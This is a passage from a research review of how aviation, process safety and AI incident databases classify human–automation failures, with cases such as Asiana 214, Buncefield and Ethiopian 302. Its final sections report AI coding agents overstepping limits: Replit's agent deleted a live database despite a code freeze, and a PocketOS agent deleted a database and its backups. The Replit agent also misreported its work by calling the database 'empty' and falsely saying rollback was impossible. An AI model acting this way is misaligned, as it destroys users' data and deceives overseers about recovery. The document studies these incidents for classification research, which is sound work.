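|---|---|---|
| Pilot unintentionally switched off speed control | Decision error | Skill-based error |
| Crew did not watch airspeed closely enough | Skill-based error | |
| Crew delayed abandoning the landing | Decision error | |
| Pilot did not call out the mode change | Skill-based error | Routine violation |
| Fatigue | Adverse mental state | Adverse physiological state |
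| Reliance on automation | Adverse mental state | |
| Nonstandard communication | Crew resource mismanagement | |
| Complex, poorly described autothrottle | Technological environment | |
| Instructor supervised the trainee inadequately | Inadequate supervision | Crew resource mismanagement |
| First-time instructor with a trainee captain | Planned inappropriate operations | Inadequate supervision |
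| Little manual flying under airline policy | Operational process | Organisational climate |

The top row is the most important one for automation, and I class it as a decision error, meaning a well-executed plan based on wrong knowledge. The pilot meant to pull the levers back, but he did not know that doing so in that mode would stop the autothrottle from controlling speed. The NTSB blames a "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic". It also calls the switching-off "unintended", which could suggest a slip, and Shappell and Wiegmann list inadvertent use of the controls as a skill-based error. The choice of category affects the remedy, because better monitoring or alarms may help with attention failures, while better training or a simpler autothrottle may help with faulty knowledge.

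Several other rows could also reasonably be coded in two ways. The missing call-out was a routine violation only if Asiana's pilots habitually skipped it and their managers let them. The NTSB says that the crew did not "consistently" follow the procedure, which is not quite enough to decide. The instructor is hard to classify because he was both a supervisor and a member of the crew. Researchers have measured how often HFACS coders disagree, and even careful coders could disagree on these rows.

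Boeing's part is also difficult to classify. The supervisory and organisational tiers follow a single chain of command, as one would expect of a scheme that began in the Navy. Boeing wrote the manual and designed the autothrottle, but it did not manage the pilots. A coder can record the result under technological environment, but the tiers above it describe the airline and have no obvious category for a manufacturer's decisions. In the 17-category version, the autothrottle itself would have been almost as hard to classify.

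### Where automation gets lost

HFACS covers automation mainly in two categories. The equipment belongs under technological environment, and the user's attitude to it, such as complacency, belongs under adverse mental states. Over-reliance, passive monitoring and mode confusion have no categories of their own. A coder would probably record both over-reliance and passive monitoring as an adverse mental state with a skill-based error. The coder would usually record mode confusion as a decision error, the same category used for bad choices about weather.

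An example in Shappell and Wiegmann's own paper shows this loss. In 1972 an airliner crew flying over the Florida Everglades at night became absorbed in a burnt-out indicator light. Somebody accidentally disconnected the automatic altitude hold, and the aircraft slowly descended into the swamp while nobody was watching the altitude. As with Asiana 214, the crew did not notice that the automation had stopped controlling something they expected it to control. Shappell and Wiegmann use the accident to illustrate poor crew coordination. That is a fair reading, but a database built on it would not connect the accident to Asiana 214 through their automation.

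Because HFACS splits the interaction into two codes, it also does not record how they are related. "Decision error" and "technological environment" together could describe a pilot who was misled by a display, or one who misread a clear display and then struggled with an awkward lever.

For Asiana 214, both descriptions are partly true. The crew could see the word HOLD on the panel that shows the automation's modes, but its meaning was harder to understand. The autothrottle normally re-engages automatically if the speed falls too low, but not in HOLD. Informa Markets describes a captain who expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed, and adds that more experienced 777 pilots knew this gap as the "FLCH trap", after the abbreviation for flight level change. Some Asiana instructors did not understand the autothrottle well either, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. The NTSB found that the autothrottle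 would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, had been off at the same time. The crew switched them off one after the other, loosely following an informal practice at the airline.

The companies involved disagreed on this question. GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014) reports Asiana's position that the autothrottle should have kept the proper speed even after the pilot put it in HOLD. Boeing disputed the NTSB's criticism of the design, citing more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings with the same automation on several models. Those figures are good evidence that confusion over HOLD rarely causes a crash, but they don't show that pilots understand the mode, since a pilot can misunderstand it for an entire career without ever needing to know better. The NTSB put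 the crew's actions in its statement of probable cause and listed the autothrottle's complexity as a contributing factor. Coding the accident in HFACS would preserve both findings but not the distinction between probable cause and contributing factor.

### The case against error categories

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, criticized the whole practice of classifying errors in a 2003 essay called *Illusions of Explanation*. His main argument is that classifying an error relabels it without explaining it. If someone asks why the Asiana crew let the speed fall, answering "a skill-based error involving a breakdown in visual scan" only repeats in technical terms that they did not look at the speed. "Complacency" is no better, because the evidence for it is usually that they did not look.

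Hindsight makes the problem worse, because pulling the levers back looks like an error to people who know about HOLD and how the flight ended. At the time, it was a sensible thing to do in an aircraft that was too high and had just started to climb. In Dekker's view, investigators haven't explained an action until they have worked out why it made sense to the person at the time, given what that person knew, wanted and was paying attention to. The pilot believed the autothrottle would protect the speed, which was a reasonable generalisation from how it behaves in almost every other situation. Assigning a code to the action records that it was an error but leaves out these details.

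The objection applies to managers as well, so adding supervisory and organisational tiers does not answer it. Calling an instructor's assignment "planned inappropriate operations" is another judgement after the fact, and it does not explain why the assignment seemed acceptable to whoever made it. Counting the codes then makes these judgements look like measurements.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because the parts interact in ways that nobody planned for. The categories rest on a model of failures and holes, which describes such accidents badly. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, issues commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process it controls. If the controller's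 model is wrong, it can issue a dangerous command that seems correct.

For Asiana 214, an analyst using this approach would start from the requirement that either the pilot or the autothrottle must keep the aircraft fast enough to fly. In the pilot's model, the autothrottle was controlling speed, but HOLD mode had left that job to the pilot. The analyst would then look for feedback that should have corrected this model. The display showed the word HOLD, but this did not convey that speed protection was no longer active. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, and the NTSB judged that such an alert might be ineffective on an approach. Finally, the analyst would move up to the manuals, the airline's training and the regulator's approval of the design.

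This approach preserves information about the interaction that HFACS loses. The analyst can record that the pilot and the autothrottle each left the speed to the other, without assigning the failure to one side. The approach also suits accidents like this one, in which the machine worked as designed.

### What layered categories can do in reply

Shappell and Wiegmann wanted HFACS to be a tool for looking across accidents, so its defenders can concede most of Dekker and Leveson's criticism, which is right about single accidents. They argued that without a shared framework, safety programmes follow fashion, and nobody can measure whether they reduce the errors they target. For example, HFACS codes the pairing of a new instructor with a trainee as planned inappropriate operations. If 20 of an airline's 100 reports carry that code, the airline probably has a rostering problem that no investigator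 working on one crash could have seen.

The categories can also lead an investigator to examine management. Coding something as a routine violation, for example, requires a search for the managers who tolerated it. Control-loop diagrams are also hard to combine. Comparing fifty of them requires sorting them by type of flaw, such as missing feedback or a wrong model, which is still classification, though with categories better suited to automation.

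It is less certain whether HFACS reveals organisational patterns in practice. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) applied the military system to commercial aviation. A 2007 study of 1,020 commercial accidents by Shappell, Wiegmann and four others found far fewer supervisory and organisational causes than causes involving the crew or the environment. That could mean that organisations seldom contribute to accidents, or that investigators seldom looked for organisational causes. Shappell and Wiegmann had observed that most investigations concentrate on the crew. HFACS can classify only the causes that investigators record, and Save and colleagues add that incident reports often contain little information.

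Asiana 214 was unusual in this respect. The NTSB made 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA and only four to the airline (NTSB letter to the FAA, 2014). The investigators identified factors in training, design and company policy through a long narrative inquiry, without using HFACS. The HFACS categories would be useful afterwards, for finding similar accidents.

HFACS has a clear advantage over the CAST/ICAO categories for comparing industries, because a decision error can happen in a chemical plant, while an undershoot has no equivalent there. Save and colleagues found that HFACS contains nothing specific to aviation, and they chose it, along with HERA and three other model-based schemes, as a starting point for SHIELD. However, its categories are very broad. "Skill-based error" could cover both a pilot who stops watching the airspeed and a plant operator who reaches for the wrong drum,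 so we would learn little about automation from finding equal counts of it in the two industries.

### No category for AI

As of December 2026, aviation authorities do not appear to have added a category for AI or machine learning to these taxonomies. The 2017 CAST/ICAO list has none, and neither do the coding instructions that ICAO taught in August 2026. ICAO says it is updating the ADREP taxonomy but has not said what will change. HFACS has no separate category either, so AI would fall under "technological environment" with all other automation.

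The closest CAST/ICAO category covers system failures outside the engines, and its notes include "errors or failures in software and database systems". It would suit an AI system that stopped running or lost its data. It is harder to apply to a vision system that runs as trained but mistakes a taxiway for a runway, because one coder might call the mistake a software error and another might say that nothing had malfunctioned. If the vision system worked acceptably and the crew trusted it too much, the category would not apply, and the AI's role would not appear in the occurrence categories, just as the autothrottle's role did not in the Asiana accident.

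The CAST/ICAO team's handling of drones suggests how it might treat mistakes by AI systems. The team fitted drones into its existing categories instead of creating a new one. In 2011 it added notes on how to code a lost data link. A lost link counts as a system failure if equipment broke and as loss of control in some other cases. In 2013 the team extended the definition of an occurrence to include unmanned aircraft. A similar note could specify when an AI system's mistake counts as a software error.

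A note of that kind would still miss accidents in which the AI did not malfunction. A separate attribute recording whether the aircraft was using an AI system, and what the system was doing, would probably work better than a 37th category. AI is a feature of the equipment, and it could be involved in an undershoot, a navigation error or a loss of control. A coder could record it in all three without first deciding whether the machine or the pilot was to blame.

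## How process safety classifies accidents

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries, chemical plants, fuel depots and similar sites. Aviation's occurrence list has three dozen kinds of event, but process safety specialists mostly count one, the loss of primary containment. The Competent Authority classed the overflow at Buncefield this way. If the record includes what people did and why, that comes later.

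This is largely because a large fire or toxic cloud nearly always begins when material leaves the vessel meant to hold it. The cause may be corrosion, a wrongly opened valve or a stuck gauge, but keeping the material in prevents the harm in every case. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* started from this principle. A spill is also easier to measure than a mistake, since engineers can estimate how many kilograms escaped. The drawback for anyone studying automation is that the main count leaves out cases where operators trust a faulty instrument, sometimes for months, without spilling anything.

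### The four tiers

Many refineries and petrochemical plants follow Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association. It has four tiers, and the American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) explains how to report the top two. Both require an unplanned or uncontrolled release from a process, plus at least one consequence from a list. These are the main ones:

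| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a worker | Death, or an injury needing days off work | A lesser injury, such as one needing more than first aid |
| Harm to an outsider | Death or hospital admission | No criterion |
| Effect on the community | Officially declared evacuation or order to shelter | No criterion |
| Fire or explosion damage | At least $100,000 | At least $2,500 |
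| Unignited petrol released outdoors within an hour | At least 500 or 1,000 kg, depending on its boiling point | At least 50 or 100 kg |

A big enough leak is therefore a Tier 1 event even if nobody is hurt and nothing burns. Companies also score the severity of each Tier 1 event, giving 1, 3, 9 or 27 points for each kind of consequence. One worker's death scores 9, for example, and several deaths score 27. API warns that the points do not equate a death with a sum of money, although adding them together can suggest that they do.

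Tier 3 covers what the American Petroleum Institute calls "challenges to safety systems", such as a tank level that passes its safe limit or an automatic shutdown that is triggered. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management, such as overdue tests of safety equipment. Both tiers are leading indicators, which can give warning before a serious release, and the institute requires companies that follow RP 754 to develop and use both. Because each company chooses its own measures, Tier 3 and 4 figures are of little use for comparing companies.

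For Tiers 1 and 2, companies convert counts into rates by dividing by the hours that employees and contractors worked and multiplying by 200,000, roughly what 100 full-time workers put in over a year. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in 2.4 million working hours has a rate of

3 ÷ 2,400,000 × 200,000 = 0.25

or one event for every 400 worker-years. API also allows a multiplier of one million, which turns the same record into 1.25, so anyone comparing two rates has to check which multiplier each company used.

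API chose working hours because companies already have the figures and the measure suits many kinds of plant. But it is awkward for studying automation. If the refinery automated half its work and still had three events a year, its rate would double to 0.5 even though it was releasing no more than before. A comparison of plants before and after they adopt AI could have the same problem.

Changes to the criteria can distort trends, as new categories do in aviation. Chemical Processing reports that API raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire and explosion damage from $25,000 to $100,000. This change moves a $50,000 fire that hurt nobody from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

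### What the records contain about causes

The tiers classify events by severity, not cause. API has a separate list of causal factors, from which the company must choose one to three. The factors fall into twelve groups, including equipment reliability, procedures, communication and human performance, plus "other". The human performance group includes an entry for a "human machine interface" that was less than adequate, and the operating limits group includes entries for limits that nobody monitored or that had no alarm.

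The guide also asks for a short description of what happened and why. One of its model answers is "LOPC from overfilling a small caustic tank due to malfunctioning level indication" (LOPC is loss of primary containment). The accident resembles Buncefield on a smaller scale. The description doesn't mention an operator, so a reader cannot tell whether someone was watching the faulty reading, had stopped watching it, or had no other way to know the level.

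Europe's main record is eMARS, the Major Accident Reporting System, which dates from 1982. EU countries must report major accidents at sites covered by the Seveso Directive, the EU law on dangerous substances. Some other countries report voluntarily. The *Commission Decision of 2 December 2008 establishing a major accident report form* sets out the form. To encourage candid reports, the European Commission withholds the names and locations of sites. It also warns that the latest three years of statistics are unreliable, because a report takes about three years to complete.

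According to the European Environment Agency's *Reporting of major accident information under the Seveso Directive (eMARS)* (2024), reporters explain an accident's causes in free text and then code them in four lists: plant or equipment, human, organisational and external. They can choose several entries from each list. This is less restrictive than API's limit of three, and it lets one accident count as both a technical and a human failure.

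In *Contributions and Consequences coming from Human and Organizational Factors to the Accidents*, Yang, Demichela and colleagues narrowed 1,128 eMARS records to the 532 that gave a human or organisational cause. Operator error appeared in 199 of them. "User-unfriendliness" appeared 18 times, and is the only entry in either list that directly describes a poor fit between people and equipment.

If a confusing screen leads someone to open the wrong valve, both entries apply, but the operator's action is much easier to see. The eleven-to-one ratio between the two entries is therefore not a reliable measure of how often operators and bad interfaces cause accidents. For simplicity, Yang and colleagues also assume that human errors and organisational factors are independent, which rules out one having led to the other. Their figure of 93% for organisational factors is a share of all the codes,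 and many accidents had several codes. As a share of accidents, it is about 87%.

The denominator matters just as much for human error. Operator error appears in 37% of the 532 selected records but only 18% of all 1,128. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, cite an estimate of 80% for the process industries. That figure may include mistakes by designers and managers, and they note that such estimates depend on how researchers define human error.

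In 317 of the 532 records, the human-error field was blank or contained "not known" or "not applicable". The European Environment Agency has removed those two options from its new form because users found them confusing, according to its manual for reporters. This should make the data cleaner, but if reporters now choose "operator error" where they would once have chosen "not known", the number of recorded operator errors will rise even if operators behave no differently.

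The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide to the same kind of indicators, with Tier 1 thresholds and severity levels like API's. CCPS also runs an incident database through which participating companies share lessons, but outsiders cannot use it to compare causes. The CSB publishes its investigations in full but states causes in sentences instead of codes, so Wen and colleagues had to fit thirty of its reports into a template before they could count anything.

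### Classifying failures before they happen

Process engineers also classify failures that have not yet occurred, and one of their main methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides the plant into sections and decides what each is supposed to do. It then combines a quantity such as flow, pressure or level with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". "More level" in a petrol tank means overfilling. The team lists the possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and considers whether the safeguards are good enough.

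A HAZOP can describe a breakdown between an operator and a control system, but only if the team thinks of it. For example, a team that applies the guideword "other than" to the level signal can consider what happens if the display shows a different level from the one in the tank, and ask how the operator would find out. But the guidewords describe deviations in the process, so a team that applies them only to pipes and tanks may record "gauge fails" as a cause without asking that question.

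ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability data in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, classifies equipment failures. A gauge can have a failure mode such as "low output" or "erratic output", while a safety switch that does nothing when needed has a "failure to function on demand". Separate fields record the physical mechanism and the cause, and the causes include operating and maintenance errors. Engineers can therefore record a person's mistake as the cause of an equipment failure, but the standard has no failure mode for working equipment that misleads the person using it.

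Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-standing distinction between errors of omission (failing to do what is required) and errors of commission (doing the wrong thing). Many methods adjust the probability of error for working conditions, known as performance factors. SPAR-H, a method for US nuclear plants, has eight: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human–machine interface, fitness for duty and work processes.

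SPAR-H starts with a 1% chance that someone will misdiagnose a problem. If the interface is missing or misleading and everything else is normal, the analyst multiplies by 50:

0.01 × 50 = 0.5

Of the three tools, human reliability analysis comes closest to describing a breakdown between person and machine, because its calculation includes the interface as a separate factor. But the result is still a probability of *human* error, and a misleading display counts only as a cause of the operator's failure.

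### Buncefield in five schemes

The gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield froze at 3:05 on the morning of the explosion. The tank had begun to overflow by 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after 6:01. Under today's criteria, the fire damage alone would put the accident in Tier 1. Even if the vapour had blown away harmlessly, the roughly 185 tonnes of petrol released would have been at least 185 times the Tier 1 threshold.

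The tier is easy to assign, but the causes are harder to classify. Like most of the schemes, the table lists the tank gauge separately from the people who relied on it.

| Scheme | The gauge | The supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| API causal factors | Equipment reliability | Human–machine interface, or limits not monitored |
| eMARS | Plant or equipment: instrument failure | Operator error, user-unfriendliness, or both |
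| HAZOP | Cause of "more level" | A safeguard that fails because the alarms use the same reading |
| ISO 14224 | Low or erratic output | No entry |
| Human reliability analysis | Misleading interface | Omission: nobody stopped the filling |

Two coders could classify the same dependence on a faulty gauge differently. A coder who begins with the equipment will probably choose instrument failure, which fits the Competent Authority's finding that the immediate cause was the failure of the gauge and the independent switch. Another who begins in the control room will notice that nobody acted on the reading when it stayed flat for two and a half hours, and may choose operator error.

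Choosing both labels does not record how they are related, a weakness that HFACS shares. A depot where a gauge broke and someone opened the wrong valve for an unrelated reason would get the same two labels. API also limits coders to three factors. The Competent Authority also criticised the filling procedures, shift handovers, workload, fault logging and communication about the switch's padlock, so a coder could choose three reasonable factors and still leave out the interface.

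"Operator error" seems a harsh label given the information the supervisors had. They had one screen for the gauging system and could fully view only one tank at a time. The window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of five windows. They also had no independent display of the flow in the pipeline filling the tank, and nobody told them when that flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

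"Over-reliance" is not quite right either, at least if it means too much trust. The Buncefield supervisors knew the system was unreliable. One had asked for a backup switch, and they had brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. They depended on the gauge largely because they had so little else, and nothing equivalent to the windscreen that the San Antonio driver could have looked through.

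A more useful record would include what information the person relied on, whether it was correct, and whether there was a practical way to check it. At Buncefield, staff relied on a tank gauge that was wrong, and they had hardly any practical way to check it. A coder could fill in these fields without deciding whom to blame, and could use the same fields for car and aircraft accidents.

### Adding conflict between people and AI

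Some process-safety researchers have begun to treat disagreement between people and machines as a separate hazard. In 2022, He Wen and colleagues published a method for assessing conflict between people and automated systems, and in 2024 Rajeevan Arunthavanathan and colleagues wrote about conflict between AI and human intelligence in process plants. Wen and Arunthavanathan later worked on the sixty-accident comparison.

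*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, a paper by Jafarli and Al-Douri for the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, examines the problem through the Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 accident. Shortly after the Boeing 737 MAX took off on 10 March 2019, a sensor on its left side began to show the nose pitched far too steeply into the oncoming air. It read 74.5 degrees, while the sensor on the right never exceeded 15.3. Software called MCAS, which used only the left sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

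The pilots stopped MCAS by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser, the tail surface that the software was moving. But the autothrottle was still on, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They restored the power so that they could move the stabiliser electrically, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed the crew's actions with Phoenix, a human reliability method. They drew a tree of five tasks from the emergency checklist, including disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, switching off the stabiliser's power and trimming by hand. At each task they looked for crew failure modes, which Phoenix divides into failures in gathering information, deciding and acting. They then used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to connect those failures to conditions such as stress and poor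 training.

The analysis found 13 occurrences of seven failure modes. Nine occurrences were in acting, three in deciding and one in gathering information. For the task of holding the control column, high stress and degraded attention raised the probability of incorrect operation from 0.00029 to 0.0008. Manual trimming had the highest probability of failure.

The study shows that an analyst can apply Phoenix to a cockpit, and its three phases give more detail than a single "operator error" label. The probabilities are less convincing, because Jafarli and Al-Douri took the base values and multipliers from earlier reliability research and did not test them against a set of flights. They consider the low error probabilities for tasks the crew completed reasonable, but they chose the failure modes knowing how the flight went.

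A more basic limitation is that every failure mode describes an error by the crew. The first officer said the manual wheel was not working, and neither pilot could in fact move it, but his remark counts as a wrong judgement because he did not identify speed as the reason. MCAS, which acted on readings from one bad sensor, is assigned no failure mode. Jafarli and Al-Douri recognise this gap and call for researchers to define failure modes for AI systems and combine them with human reliability methods.

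MCAS was also conventional automation that followed fixed rules, so the accident is evidence about human–automation failure and only an analogy for AI. AI does not appear in API's causal factors or in the human and organisational entries that Yang and colleagues list for eMARS. If a learned model estimated a tank's level wrongly, coders could disagree about whether to classify the cause as equipment reliability or design, much as they could with an aircraft's vision system.

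### What other domains could borrow

Severity tiers would suit road transport, where US regulators already collect reports of crashes that vary widely in seriousness. If the thresholds stayed the same from year to year, researchers could compare serious crashes with other serious crashes. It would also be worth dividing crash counts by automated miles, as process safety divides event counts by working hours. Agreement may come slowly. A task force of the ICCA, the chemical industry's international association, took more than two years to recommend a single event rate in line with RP 754.

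Leading indicators may be the most valuable idea for studying automation, because they can reveal reliance before it does harm. A carmaker could count how often its vehicles warn drivers to look at the road, much as a refinery counts high-level alarms. Neither count proves over-reliance, but investigators could look into a rising rate before anyone died.

Several problems at Buncefield could have supplied such indicators. The gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the highest of the gauge's alarms, and some worked 84 hours in seven days. But staff did not enter the 14 failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was sticking. Supervisors could often restore the reading by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle, which left no record to count.

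## How AI incident databases and researchers classify human–AI failure

AI incident databases rely mostly on news reports and have little data like that from aircraft flight recorders or plant control systems. Their categories describe the technology that failed, the harm that followed, or who caused the harm and when. Few describe what happened between the AI system and the person using it, although researchers have begun to address this.

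A software accident from July 2025 is a useful test of these categories. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. He had told the agent to change nothing, an instruction known as a code freeze. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

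Lemkin found out afterwards from the agent. PC Gamer reports that it told him the database "appears empty" and confirmed that it was responsible only when he asked. It also wrongly told him that he could not roll the project back to an earlier version, but he later recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. SaaStr adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could ignore Lemkin's instruction.

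A useful record of this accident would therefore show that Lemkin did not know what the agent was doing, could not make it obey the freeze, and could undo the damage but at first thought he couldn't.

### Technical causes

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near harm involving AI. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor present a taxonomy designed for it, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Annotators record what the system was for, how its developers built it, and what technical fault caused it to fail. News reports nearly always reveal the goal but seldom the fault, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".

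In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man'sArabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal was clearly translation, and the reports mention that Facebook had moved to neural networks. To work out the fault, coders check which methods and faults other coders assigned to earlier incidents with the same goal, and add their own expertise. In this case they arrive at limited training data and "distributional bias", a skew in the data the system learned from.

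This procedure extracts a lot of information from limited evidence, but it can also spread mistakes. If early coders wrongly blamed biased data for translation errors, later coders will find precedents for making the same mistake. When Pittaras and McGregor's team had coded about 12% of the database, roughly half the labels were only "potential". GMF also has no category for the police's part in the arrest. They acted on an incorrect machine translation, which looks like over-reliance.

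For the Replit case, a coder could enter code generation as the goal and a language model as the method, since The Stack names the two Claude models that Lemkin's agent used. The coder could mark the fault as "potential" at best. Even if Replit published the fault, the label would describe the agent and leave out whether Lemkin could have stopped it.

### Harms

Other taxonomies classify the damage. One is the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the framework separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and has categories such as financial loss and violations of human rights.

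AIAAIC, a second public repository, covers incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes the taxonomy that volunteers developed from AIAAIC's records. The taxonomy has nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These divide into 69 specific harms, and one incident can involve several. Coders mark a harm as actual only if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and as potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

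That rule makes the coding depend on which article the coder reads. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news and labels them automatically. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for counting the event as an incident. Four days after the entry's date, Nolan reported that Lemkin had recovered the data. A coder who read only the early reports would record a permanent loss rather than the temporary one Nolan described.

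The lists of harms differ too. In a comparison by Abercrombie and colleagues, reputational harm appears in the AIAAIC and OECD schemes but not in CSET's. The embarrassment to Replit, whose chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", would therefore count as a harm in two of the three schemes.

### Who, why and when

The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether the responsible entity was a human, an AI, or something else, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. A companion taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains, including misinformation, misuse, and AI system safety.

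In the AI Incident Database, software coded the Replit deletion (*Incident 1152*) using both MIT taxonomies. It assigned the codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", with "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The "AI" code is debatable, because someone who thinks that Lemkin should have read the guide, or that Replit should have prevented the agent from accessing the live database, might choose "human". There is no obvious code for a failure that the human and the AI share.

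Broad codes also hide differences that matter to users. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management company. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The codes "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment" fit both this accident and Replit's, even though Lemkin could still restore his data and PocketOS had lost its backups.

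### Several taxonomies in one database

The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies rather than choosing one, because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The Replit record, for example, has only the MIT codes. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a separate website, comes closer to full coverage. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker uses a language model to rate each incident in the database on 13 kinds of harm, ten of them based on CSET's.

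Sidhu and colleagues think the variety may be useful, because what failed and what harm resulted are different questions. They worry more about categories going out of date. If researchers had fixed a list of AI methods before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, coders would now have to put most incidents under "other". GMF avoids this by letting coders add labels as they go, but this makes its classifications harder to compare over time, as with other event-driven taxonomies.

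The table shows how each scheme would classify the Replit deletion. The MIT codes come from the database, and the others are the most natural choices given the published facts.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical causes | Code generation; language model; fault uncertain |
| CSET | Harm | Tangible, if a temporary loss of data counts |
| AIAAIC | Harm | Financial and business; reputational |
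| MIT causal | Entity, intent and timing | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| MIT domain | Type of risk | Lack of capability or robustness |

None of these codes records what Lemkin knew or what he could stop or undo. The AI Incident Database's written description does mention his instructions and the false claim about rollback. But a researcher looking for every case in which an AI system misled someone about recovery could not find them by category and would have to read the descriptions one by one.

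### How Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy

Wang and colleagues set out to classify the interaction itself. They took 3,754 records from the databases as they stood on 17 June 2026, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. To find incidents involving agents, they searched for 98 named products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

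They then excluded 255 records, leaving 695 incidents. Of the excluded records, 135 were not about a deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 described harm that had not arisen between an agent and the people around it. To test these exclusions, two of the researchers independently screened 50 records and reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

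The researchers screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, and 23 qualified as relevant incidents. If the same rate held for the rest, the search missed about 230, or roughly a quarter of all relevant incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents are a bigger problem for the counts than for the list of categories.

The researchers define an agent broadly, as any AI system that perceives inputs, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goals, so the 695 incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding agents. They coded 453 incidents as low-autonomy, meaning the person took part in each step, and 242 as high-autonomy, meaning the agent led and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results.

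Two of the researchers developed the categories from 200 incidents and revised them more than sixteen times. They grouped the categories into three stages adapted from earlier design guidelines for human–AI interaction: during the interaction, when something has gone wrong, and over time. They required each category to rest on evidence in the source reports rather than guesses about anyone's state of mind.

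Both researchers then coded the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, and divided the remaining 556 between them. The table gives the number of incidents in each category and the kappa for those 139.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | 0.85 |
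| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | 0.89 |
| **When wrong** | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |
| **Over time** | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
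| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 | 0.81 |

The rows add up to 1,142 labels, or about 1.6 per incident, because coders assigned every mode that the sources supported. A one-label rule like the one in the sixty-accident study would have discarded about 40% of the labels. Agreement is high, but the two coders had written the definitions and spent many rounds settling their differences. Behavioural drift has the lowest kappa, perhaps because a coder has to judge how a system changed over weeks, and a news report may describe only the end.

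### Failures of control, before and after

Several of the modes concern a person's control over the agent and differ in timing. "Insufficient control" means that people cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. Wang and colleagues use Replit as their high-autonomy example because its agent made changes despite Lemkin's code freeze.

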